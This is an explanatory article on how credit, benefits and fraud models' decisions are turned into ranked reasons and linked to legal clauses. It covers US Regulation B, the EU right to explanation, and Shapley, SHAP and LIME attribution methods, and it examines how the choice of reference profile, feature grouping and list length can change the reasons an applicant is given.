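# Faithfulness and gaming of explanations that tie model decisions to regulatory clauses

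## What these explanations are and which laws require them

An explanation of a model-assisted decision tells a person why an organization refused, reduced or blocked something, such as a loan, a welfare benefit or a card payment. Several bodies of law require these explanations. Software increasingly supplies their content by computing which facts most affected the model's output and matching those facts to the wording of a law, a regulation or an internal policy. Researchers study how faithful the explanations are, meaning how accurately they represent what the model did in the case at hand. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Researchers also study how easily the organization, or someone who alters the input, can game an explanation by changing which reasons rank highest.

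### One denied loan

The rules on stated reasons are most detailed in US consumer credit. In an invented example, a woman applies online for a $12,000 personal loan. The lender runs her application through a model, a program that has learned from past borrowers' records to predict who will repay. Each fact that goes into the model is called a feature. The model turns her features into a score, and a higher score means a safer borrower. The lender approves anyone who scores at or above a threshold of 620. She scores 588, so the lender declines her application.

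The lender can tell from the score that she fell 32 points short, but not which facts lowered it. A second calculation gives each feature an attribution, a number for how much that feature contributed to this particular score. Attributions are measured against a comparison case, called the reference profile. This lender uses an applicant who just qualified with a score of 620.

| Feature | This applicant | Applicant who just qualified | Attribution (points) |
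|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | 3 | 1 | −21 |
| Share of card limits in use | 82% | 45% | −14 |
| Time in current job | 7 months | 30 months | −6 |
| Recent applications for credit | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Annual income | $58,000 | $51,000 | +11 |

The attributions add up to −32, which is the whole gap. The lender ranks the features that lowered her score and prints the top three in a letter. This ranked list, limited to a fixed number of entries (k, here three), is the reason list. Her recent credit applications lowered her score by two points, too little to make the list, so she will not learn that they counted against her. A final step, the clause link, connects each reason to a provision of a law, a regulation or a written policy. In a benefits case, that provision might be the eligibility rule that the claimant failed to meet.

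Three parties have a stake in the letter. The lender is the decision-maker, which uses the model and issues the explanation, whether or not it built the model. The applicant is the affected person. An outside checker, such as a regulator, court, auditor or researcher, may later want to know whether the three reasons are true. The lender can rerun the model as often as it likes, while the applicant has only the letter and the checker has only what the lender provides, voluntarily or because the law requires it.

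### What US law asks of the letter

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 originally prohibited credit discrimination by sex or marital status. Congress widened it in 1976 to cover race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the implementing rules, Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

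Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9), a creditor that takes adverse action must give the applicant specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Besides refusing an application, adverse action can include closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The resulting adverse action notice must indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the action. A creditor cannot satisfy the rule by writing that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "your score was 588" would not be enough in the invented case.

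The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, gives most of the practical detail. A creditor must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the denial, the creditor may name only factors that the system scored and may not leave out any that was a principal reason. For example, if the creditor based the denial on the age of the applicant's car, it must give that as a reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

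The same document requires much less explanation of what a reason means. A creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence." The woman in the example could lawfully receive the reason "time in current job" with no indication of how long would have been enough. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. It accepts various methods for choosing them, including a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Careful readers disagree about what makes a reason "principal."

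Several of the comments cover decisions that involve both a model and a person. If the model rejects the application, the reasons must come from the factors the model scored. If the application passes the model but a loan officer refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same facts. If the score falls in a gray band and the officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. When a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic denial, the creditor must disclose that fact. A creditor with enough data to decide also cannot give "incomplete application" as its reason. Under these rules, the notice must explain the step at which the application failed, and an accurate account of some other step does not satisfy them.

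A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a second list that applicants can easily mistake for the first. A creditor that used a credit score in taking adverse action must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries on the report was one of them. Those factors explain the score but not necessarily the creditor's decision, which may rest on income or on the creditor's own model, so the CFPB treats disclosing them as insufficient under ECOA. The FCRA factors must be listed in order of their effect on the score. The FCRA's notice duty also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports.

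### Guidance that came and went

None of this text mentions machine learning. The CFPB addressed the subject in two circulars, which are policy statements directed at the agencies that enforce consumer financial law. The earlier one, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), considers a creditor whose algorithm is too complex for it to identify the reasons for a denial. The CFPB concluded that the creditor may not use the algorithm, because ECOA and Regulation B apply to every credit decision regardless of the technology. It also said that a creditor's failure to understand its own methods is not a defense.

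An endnote in that circular applies to the invented case. Many lenders compute reasons after the fact, with a separate method that approximates the model. The CFPB pointed out that creditors must still be able to validate the accuracy of these approximations, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". The circular did not describe what would count as satisfactory validation.

The next year, the CFPB addressed how creditors word their reasons. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and a creditor whose model uses unusual data may be tempted to choose the closest one. The CFPB rejected this practice in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). It reasoned that if an algorithm denies credit because of the applicant's profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely fail the legal test, even if the creditor believes that profession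 matters only as a sign of future income. A creditor that cuts a credit line because of where a customer shops would likely need to name the type of establishment, its location or the goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. The CFPB also noted that specificity may matter more because creditors need not explain how a factor relates to the decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents covered by a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Acting Director Russell Vought gave three grounds: the Bureau would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody's claim to have relied on the old documents was strong enough to justify keeping them. The notice does not specifically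 criticize either circular's interpretation of ECOA, and it describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The legal effect is smaller than the list suggests. The CFPB says its circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties, and the withdrawal did not change the language on accuracy and principal reasons in Regulation B and its official interpretation. Creditors and applicants lost an official application of that language to machine learning. A lender that writes "insufficient projected income" when it means "profession" must still reconcile that with the duty to describe the scored factors accurately, but no current CFPB example settles whether it can. The practical effect may be larger, because the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcement against firms that depart from withdrawn guidance. Much of the enforcement now depends on state attorneys general, bank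 supervisors and other federal agencies, which also enforce consumer financial law.

### The 2026 rule

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B. The main change concerns the "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately burdens a protected group and lacks a legitimate justification. Regulation B had referred to the doctrine since 1977, based on the legislative history, but the amended section 1002.6(a) states that ECOA does not provide for it. A neutral criterion remains unlawful if someone designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programs for particular groups.

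The CFPB amended sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15, along with parts of the commentary, but did not change the notice duty in section 1002.9. Under one revised comment, a creditor that rejects someone from a special credit program must still notify the applicant as section 1002.9 requires.

The reach of the change is less certain. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considered it unclear whether courts would accept the Bureau's interpretation. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still permits such claims for mortgages and that some state laws permit them more widely.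 On that account, the rule matters most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance, the group that includes the invented application.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, covered lending, government services, insurance, housing and employment, among other fields. A business that used a high-risk system in an adverse decision had to disclose the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the kinds and sources of data involved. It also had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. These requirements went well beyond Regulation B, which a creditor can satisfy by naming the factors behind a decision. The legislature has since amended the act, and businesses will have to follow the amended version, which takes effect in January 2027.

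### The European right to an explanation

In European law, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person may demand human intervention, express their view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Unlike with the US notice, the affected person has to ask for this information.

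It was unclear for years how much that phrase required, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment had been made, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. This explanation contradicted the decision, and the Vienna court that referred the case saw clear indications that it was factually wrong.

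The expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Complexity does not excuse the company from giving this explanation, and neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough on its own.

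The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The woman in the example might be told that she would have passed with one late payment instead of three and 45% of her card limits in use instead of 82%. Regulation B does not require this. The Court also held that if the Vienna court finds a difference between the favorable score Dun & Bradstreet sent to CK and the profile it actually used, the company must explain that difference. A company that claims trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests case by case. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

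Dun & Bradstreet computed the score, but the phone company turned CK away. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had already held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract. A scoring company can therefore owe the explanation directly, whereas ECOA places the duty on the creditor.

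Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III significantly affects a person who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation, from the organization using the system, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so someone whose payment was blocked by a fraud model may have no claim under Article 86. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

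It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the postponed requirements are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and that the new date for Annex III uses is December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections, which suggests that it has applied since August 2, 2026, along with most of the Act. But the right depends on a system being "high-risk", and Article 6, which gives Annex III systems that status, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. A lender can argue that no system has the status before December 2027, so no one can invoke the right until then. An applicant can reply that the list in Annex III already exists and that lawmakers could have named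 Article 86 if they had wanted to delay it. The lender's argument looks somewhat stronger, though a court would have to settle it. The GDPR right does not depend on that timetable.

### What stated reasons are for

Courts and legislators have given two main purposes for making creditors state reasons, which the federal appeals court in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983) described as consumer protection and education. The requirement protects consumers because, as a later appeals court reasoned in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. It educates applicants by giving them reasons they can act on. The Senate report of 1976 expected people to use the reasons to improve their credit standing, or to correct the mistake where the creditor had relied on wrong or inadequate information.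 The 2022 circular, though withdrawn, collects these authorities. The European right has a purpose close to education, since the Court of Justice held that it mainly exists to let people state their view and contest the decision.

Deterrence depends on a complete and accurate list of factors and a reader who can recognize a suspicious one, whether or not the applicant can do anything about it. The 2026 rule weakens this deterrence. A notice may still reveal that a neutral factor drove a denial, but on the CFPB's reading, a disproportionate effect on a protected group is no longer enough for an ECOA claim.

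How much an applicant can correct depends on what she can check or change. The woman in the example can dispute a late payment that belongs to someone else, and she can pay down her credit cards before she applies again. She can do little about her short time in her current job except wait, and the notice need not state how long.

The purposes can conflict over the same list. Suppose the age of her car had been the largest factor. A regulator looking for a proxy for race or income would want to see it, but she could do little about it except buy a newer car. If the lender listed "share of card limits in use" instead, the advice would sound more helpful to her. But she might follow it and be refused again, and the regulator would not learn that the car's age had affected the decision.

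## How a model's score becomes a ranked list of reasons

The three reasons in the invented letter depended on the lender's choices as well as the model. The lender chose the reference profile, how to divide the score gap among the features, and how many reasons to list. A lender may also merge related features into broader factors before ranking them, and it must put each reason into words. A different choice at any of these steps may give the applicant a different list.

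### Reading points off a scorecard

The calculation is easiest with a scorecard, a simple model that lenders used long before machine learning. A scorecard divides each feature into bands, assigns each band a fixed number of points and adds up the points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how the points are calculated. The lender divides the share of past defaulters who fall in a band by the share of borrowers who repaid and fall in the same band, then takes the logarithm of that ratio, called the weight of evidence. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of other borrowers had three or more late payments, the ratio is 3 and the weight of evidence is about 1.1. The lender then multiplies this by a regression coefficient, which accounts for overlap with the other features.

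Because the points add up, each feature's share of the gap is the applicant's points for that feature minus the reference's. If the lender in the invented example used a scorecard, the woman would lose 21 points on late payments because three late payments earn 21 fewer points than one, whatever else is in her file. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo, gives the general rule for any additive model, which is to take the feature's effect at the applicant's value and subtract its effect at the reference's value.

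Even here, the lender has to choose whom to compare her with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with the average of applicants at or just above the pass mark, a comparison with the average of all applicants, and any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two averages can rank the reasons differently. The woman earned 14 points fewer than the just-qualified applicant for card use and 6 fewer for time in her job. Suppose that applicants as a whole also averaged 14 points more than her for card use, but 18 more for time in the job. Against that average, her short time in the job would rank above her card use.

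### When features interact

Subtraction does not work when the effect of one feature depends on another, as it usually does in machine-learning models. These models typically predict a probability of default, p, which analysts often explain on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A 10% chance of default means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of about −2.2. Higher log-odds mean more risk, so a positive attribution on this scale counts against the applicant.

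Suppose a reference profile has low utilization (the share of card limits in use) and a long credit history. High utilization alone would add 1 to its log-odds, and a short history alone would add 0.5. An applicant with both high utilization and a short history has log-odds 2.5 above the reference, so 1.0 of the gap comes from the combination. One way to divide the gap between the two features is to change the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time, and record how much each change adds. These amounts depend on the order, so the analyst tries both orders and averages each feature's amounts.

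| Order of switching | Added by utilization | Added by short history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history first | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. With K features, the Shapley value of feature k is

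$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all features, S is a set of features already switched to the applicant's values, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output with those features switched. The bracket is the marginal effect, which is how much the output changes when feature k is switched next. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. With two features, both fractions are one half. With three features there are six orders, and a feature's marginal effect gets a weight of one third when it switches first, one third when it switches last, and one sixth for each of the two cases where it switches second.

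Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a short set of axioms, including that the shares must add up to the whole gap and that a feature that never changes the output must receive nothing. The axioms do not establish that a lender should use the shares to rank reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule gives 2 to each of the interacting features, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilization figure alone would remove the full 4. If that figure were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

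### SHAP and LIME

A model usually cannot run with a feature missing, so the software must substitute something for it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the common options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The software can insert the value from a single reference profile. It can average the model's output over values drawn from a reference population without regard to the applicant's other features, which gives a marginal value. Or it can average only over people who share the applicant's known features, which gives a conditional value. Marginal and conditional values agree when the features are independent, but credit features rarely are.

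SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies the Shapley formula to such averages. It starts from the model's average output over some population. Unless the lender limits that population to approved applicants, SHAP explains why an applicant looks riskier than average, not why she failed to qualify. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so most software takes shortcuts. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of models built from decision trees.

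Conditional averages can also credit a feature for information it merely shares with others. Sudjianto and Burakov measured this in simulated credit records whose true risk formula they had written. They used conditional averages to divide the evidence about default among six groups of features. Among 200 declined applicants, installment debt received 0.129 log-odds on average. When they deleted installment debt from the risk formula, its share fell only to 0.116, because people with more of it also tended to show other signs of financial stress.

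LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the attributions. The formula is a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model near that one record. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021) lists inaccurate surrogates among the well-known pitfalls of after-the-fact explanation.

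Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit denials because the declined applicant and the approved reference may be far apart, and a straight line that fits near one may miss the other. In the two-feature example, suppose the joint effect grows in proportion to both features. Every close copy of the applicant has high utilization and a short history, so the slope for each feature includes the entire joint effect. LIME would give about 2.0 for utilization and 1.5 for short history, which add up to 3.5, but the gap to the reference is only 2.5.

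### Baseline Shapley in a credit denial

Nair and colleagues instead adapted Baseline Shapley, a variant that Sundararajan and Najmi proposed in 2020. It fills in each absent feature with the value from one fixed reference profile, as in the two-feature table above. The lender needs only the model's output for every mixture of the applicant's values and the reference's, not averages over a population. Ten features require 1,024 outputs. The Wells Fargo team considers up to about 20 features practical, which requires roughly a million outputs. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues.

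To demonstrate it, the team simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten features, taking each feature's distribution from credit bureau data. They trained a neural network in which increasing any of six features could move the predicted risk in only one direction, so that, for example, another past-due account could never lower it. They argue that credit models should generally meet this condition, because an applicant cannot make sense of a denial that violates it. The constrained network predicted defaults on new data slightly better than an unconstrained one.

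The simulated lender declined anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeded 25%. The team used the 75th percentile of each feature as the reference profile, which had a predicted risk of 1.6%. One declined applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%, which put her log-odds of default 3.24 above the reference. The age of her oldest credit account contributed 1.93 of this difference, or about 60%, and her credit inquiries in the past 12 months contributed 1.01, or 31%.

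Those percentages break down the applicant's distance from a very safe reference customer. She missed the 25% cutoff by only 0.22 log-odds, and the other 3.02 lies between the cutoff and the reference customer. The attributions account exactly for the gap the team chose to explain, but most of that gap had no bearing on whether she passed.

### Choosing the reference profile

According to Nair and colleagues, lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best possible value of every feature. They consider the median or another percentile more reasonable. The nearest profile that the lender would approve is the most favorable reference for the applicant, since it requires the smallest changes. But the lender has to estimate from data where the cutoff lies among the features, and it may struggle to explain to customers why each applicant gets a different reference. The lender can also let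 only some features vary when it searches for the nearest profile, because applicants can change some facts more easily than others.

In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the choice of reference applicants affected the leading reason for a decline far more than the model's errors did. The simulated lender declined the riskiest 20% of applicants, compared each of them with 50 others who had only just passed, and averaged the 50 sets of Baseline Shapley values. One version drew the 50 at random from the near-passing group, and the other used the 50 whom the model's decision trees sorted most similarly to the declined applicant. Switching from random to similar references changed the leading reason for 32% of declined applicants. Keeping the random references but replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which removed the model's errors, changed it for about 7%.

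They chose one applicant because of an unusually large swing. The applicant was using 53% of a revolving credit limit of about $31,000 and had an account more than 90 days past due.

| | 50 random near-passing applicants | 50 most similar near-passing applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilization in the comparison group | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account 30 or more days past due | 54% | 100% |
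| Attribution to late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution to revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution to age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including other factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

When everyone in the comparison group has also paid late, late payment no longer sets the applicant apart, but heavy card use does. Both columns account for the full gap, so there is no arithmetic reason to prefer one over the other.

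The third attribution is odd because the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov deliberately wrote a risk formula in which a young file lowers risk when utilization is high, so this long history counted as a disadvantage against the random group and ranked second. A US notice need not state the direction of a factor, so it could read "length of credit history", which the applicant would almost certainly take to mean that the history was too short.

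### Merging related features into factors

Credit models often contain several measures of the same thing, which causes problems when software switches features one at a time. For example, utilization is the card balance divided by the credit limit. If the software inserts the reference's limit but keeps the applicant's balance and utilization, it creates a record that no applicant could have. Even a possible mixture may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's output unreliable. The usual remedy is to treat related features as one factor and switch them together. Hall, Cox and colleagues add that grouping can bring marginal and conditional explanations into agreement and may make notices more meaningful to customers.

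Grouping features into factors can also change the list of reasons. A second applicant in the Wells Fargo demonstration had a predicted default risk of 85.8% and several past-due accounts. The team computed this applicant's attributions for ten separate features and again for five factors.

| Rank | Ten separate features | Five factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts 30 days past due, +1.85 | Past-due accounts and amounts, +4.48 |
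| 2 | Total amount past due, +1.71 | Credit age, +1.79 |
| 3 | Credit age, +1.57 | None |
| 4 | Accounts 60 days past due, +0.98 | None |

If the features are kept separate, a notice limited to two reasons would list this applicant's past-due debts twice and omit credit age. Grouping them removes the repetition and moves credit age into second place. No other factor counted against the applicant.

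Separate measures of one factor can also drop off the list instead of crowding it. If a factor worth 1.2 consists of two measures worth 0.6 each, another feature worth 0.8 outranks both until the lender merges them. The effect of splitting therefore depends on how large each part is compared with the other candidates.

A lender cannot calculate a factor's attribution by adding up those of its features. The separate attributions of the three past-due measures sum to 4.55, but the group receives 4.48, while credit age rises from 1.57 to 1.79, because grouping changes which orders of switching enter the average. The difference is small here, but Sudjianto and Burakov warn that, for this reason, feature-level output from TreeSHAP cannot in general be combined into group values. They also point out that a large attribution for a group such as "revolving credit" does not show whether the problem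 is a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. The lender still has to choose which to name.

### Cutting the list and wording it

A fixed list length k can be too small or too large. For the applicant with past-due accounts, a list of separate features includes credit age only if k is at least 3. For the other Wells Fargo applicant, the top two features account for 91% of the gap. A third reason would be her credit card inquiries over the past 24 months, which contributed less than 6% and largely repeat the inquiries already listed.

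Cutting the list also removes the size of each factor's contribution. A factor responsible for 60% of the gap and one responsible for 6% each get one line, and the applicant doesn't see the factors that worked in her favor. In the table of near-passing applicants, the late payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, which is possible only because other parts of the record narrowed the gap.

Finally, the lender translates each factor into words. The sample checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has 23 reasons, plus a line for "other". The appendix also has a sample letter for scoring systems, in which the lender tells the applicant that she did not earn enough points and lists four reasons, such as "insufficient credit experience" and "type of occupation".

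Two of the three reasons in the invented example fit entries on the checklist. The late payments fit the entry for delinquent credit obligations, and the time in her current job fits "length of employment". The third reason, the share of card limits in use, has no entry. The nearest one is "excessive obligations in relation to income", but the model did not compare her obligations with her income. The rule against checking the closest reason still applies even though the circulars were withdrawn, because it is also in the appendix, which is part of the regulation. For instance, a creditor that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". The lender should therefore add a line about card use in its own words.

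### Counterfactual explanations

The main alternative to a ranked list is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the applicant's facts that would have reversed the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested a similar kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) classes both as "feature-highlighting" explanations, because each points the applicant to a few features out of many.

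A counterfactual depends on the cutoff, whereas an attribution depends on it only if the lender chose the reference based on the cutoff. In the two-feature example, the applicant's log-odds are 2.5 above the reference. If the lender's cutoff is 0.8 above the reference, low utilization alone would bring her down to 0.5 and get her approved, but a long history alone would bring her down only to 1.0, which is still too high. If the lender raises the cutoff to 1.2, either change is enough. The Shapley values are 1.5 and 1.0 at both cutoffs, so she could not learn from them which change would get her approved.

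Counterfactuals also require choices. Several changes may reverse the same decision, so the lender must define which is smallest, for example by deciding how many months of waiting count as much as paying off $1,000 of card debt. It must also decide which features may change at all. Sometimes no single change reverses the decision. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a useful counterfactual has to name both.

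## How a reason is linked to a clause

After a lender writes its reasons, it may still have to link them to a law, a regulation or a written policy. For the invented loan, there is little law to link to, because no statute sets the number of late payments that disqualifies a borrower, and the pass mark of 620 comes from the lender's own policy. For a benefits agency, by contrast, the law sets the income limit, and a denial must be based on that limit or another eligibility condition.

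### What a citation can claim

Citing a clause can mean claiming that it requires an explanation, that it set the criterion the decision-maker applied, or that someone breached it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a match between a reason and legal text does not show which one is true.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from July 2027. According to *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), its Article 76(5) lets a bank use AI in deciding whether to refuse a customer only if a person is meaningfully involved and the customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. A refusal letter that cites this article shows that the customer is entitled to reasons, but not which test the bank applied to her or whether the reasons it gave are the real ones. The same gap exists in US credit. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if notices did not have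 to be faithful, a creditor could deny credit because of a protected characteristic and list an innocuous reason instead.

State rules for CalFresh, California's food-assistance program, set eligibility conditions on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status, and a county that denies benefits must send a notice explaining the legal basis. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to turn these rules into logical constraints, each linked to the provision it came from. They used published appeal decisions to reconstruct the counties' explanations in 50 cases, and a solver checked whether each explanation was consistent with the rules. If it was not, the solver returned a minimal set of conflicting constraints and the provisions behind them.

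Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla stress that a conflict means only that the explanation fails to justify the decision, which may still be correct. For example, a county might quote an outdated income limit to a household that is also over the current one. A correct citation also does not show that a household broke the law, since earning too much for CalFresh is legal.

In fraud detection, it is easy to mistake a transaction that matches a suspicious pattern for a breach of the law. *AMLNet* (2025) describes a system that generates artificial money-laundering transactions and then tries to detect them. Every transaction it flagged matched at least one pattern associated with AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, and the paper presents this as complete regulatory coverage. But an honest customer's payments can also match a laundering pattern, and whether someone laundered money depends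 on where it came from. The result also counts only flagged transactions, while a measure of coverage would need to include any laundering the system missed.

### Tables and text search

A lender's compliance staff can write a table in advance that maps each feature or factor to a reason code, the wording for the letter and, where one exists, the provision or policy paragraph. When "months in current job" is among the reasons for a decision, the software looks up its row and prints "length of employment". A badly written row puts the same error in every letter that uses it, but a reviewer can find the error by reading the table. The table also cannot capture anything that varies from case to case, such as whether a long or a short credit history counted against the applicant.

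Text search uses a query instead of the table. The software divides a policy document into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. *CredWise* (Tiwari, September 2026), a research prototype, combines this search with a credit model trained on Lending Club loans. The model predicts default from 18 features, SHAP computes the attributions, and the search finds passages in a nine-section lending policy. A human reviewer sees the SHAP evidence and the policy text in separate parts of the output. The policy text has no effect on the predicted probability of default.

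Tiwari tested the search on 28 questions, each labeled with the section that should answer it. Vector search ranked the right section first for 26 questions, and keyword search for 20. Both ranked it in the top five for every question, but this is a weak test because there are only nine sections, and five chosen at random would include the right one 56% of the time. Tiwari checked the full package on only one applicant, whose predicted chance of default was 61%, above the cutoff of 23%. The package contained four features that raised her risk, three that lowered it and two policy passages, and the check confirmed that all the expected parts were there.

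None of this shows that the two passages governed the applicant's case. Suppose the policy caps debt at 40% of income and the applicant's debt is 30%. The model may still treat 30% as risky, and a search for "debt-to-income ratio" will find the cap. A reviewer who sees a large attribution next to the cap could wrongly conclude that the applicant exceeded it.

### Language models that write the reasons

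Financial institutions are also experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values, rule outputs or policy logic into prose for staff, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 finance professionals. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in use at the Singapore bank OCBC. It looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money.

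Each week the OCBC model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 customers, of whom analysts can investigate about 100. It uses 280 features, so TreeSHAP produces 280 attributions per customer. The software keeps the ten largest in absolute size, including any that lowered the score. It passes these to a language model with each feature's name, meaning, value and direction of effect, along with benchmarks from other customers. The language model must return a list of red flags in a fixed format and name the features that support each one. The prompt forbids citing any other feature. For example, the language model turns a positive attribution for a variable named "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum" into "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline".

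The red flags refer to recognized patterns of mule behavior (typologies), such as money passing straight through an account, and not to legal provisions. Analysts, who make the final decision, confirmed 89% of the model's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's earlier rules. The higher rate is evidence that the model picks the right customers, but the narratives could still give the wrong reasons for a correct alert.

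The attributions can also conflict with the typologies. Across 400 customers, the customer's age had the largest average attribution, with older customers scoring as riskier, but age is not among the typologies in Zhang and colleagues' scoring guide. A narrative has to either follow the attributions and present a customer's age as suspicious, or follow the typologies and leave out what may be the largest factor. Ten features may also be too few. The top 15 accounted for only about 46% of the total attribution across those customers, although any one customer's ten largest may account for more. The language models also made errors about the ten features, such as misreporting SHAP values.

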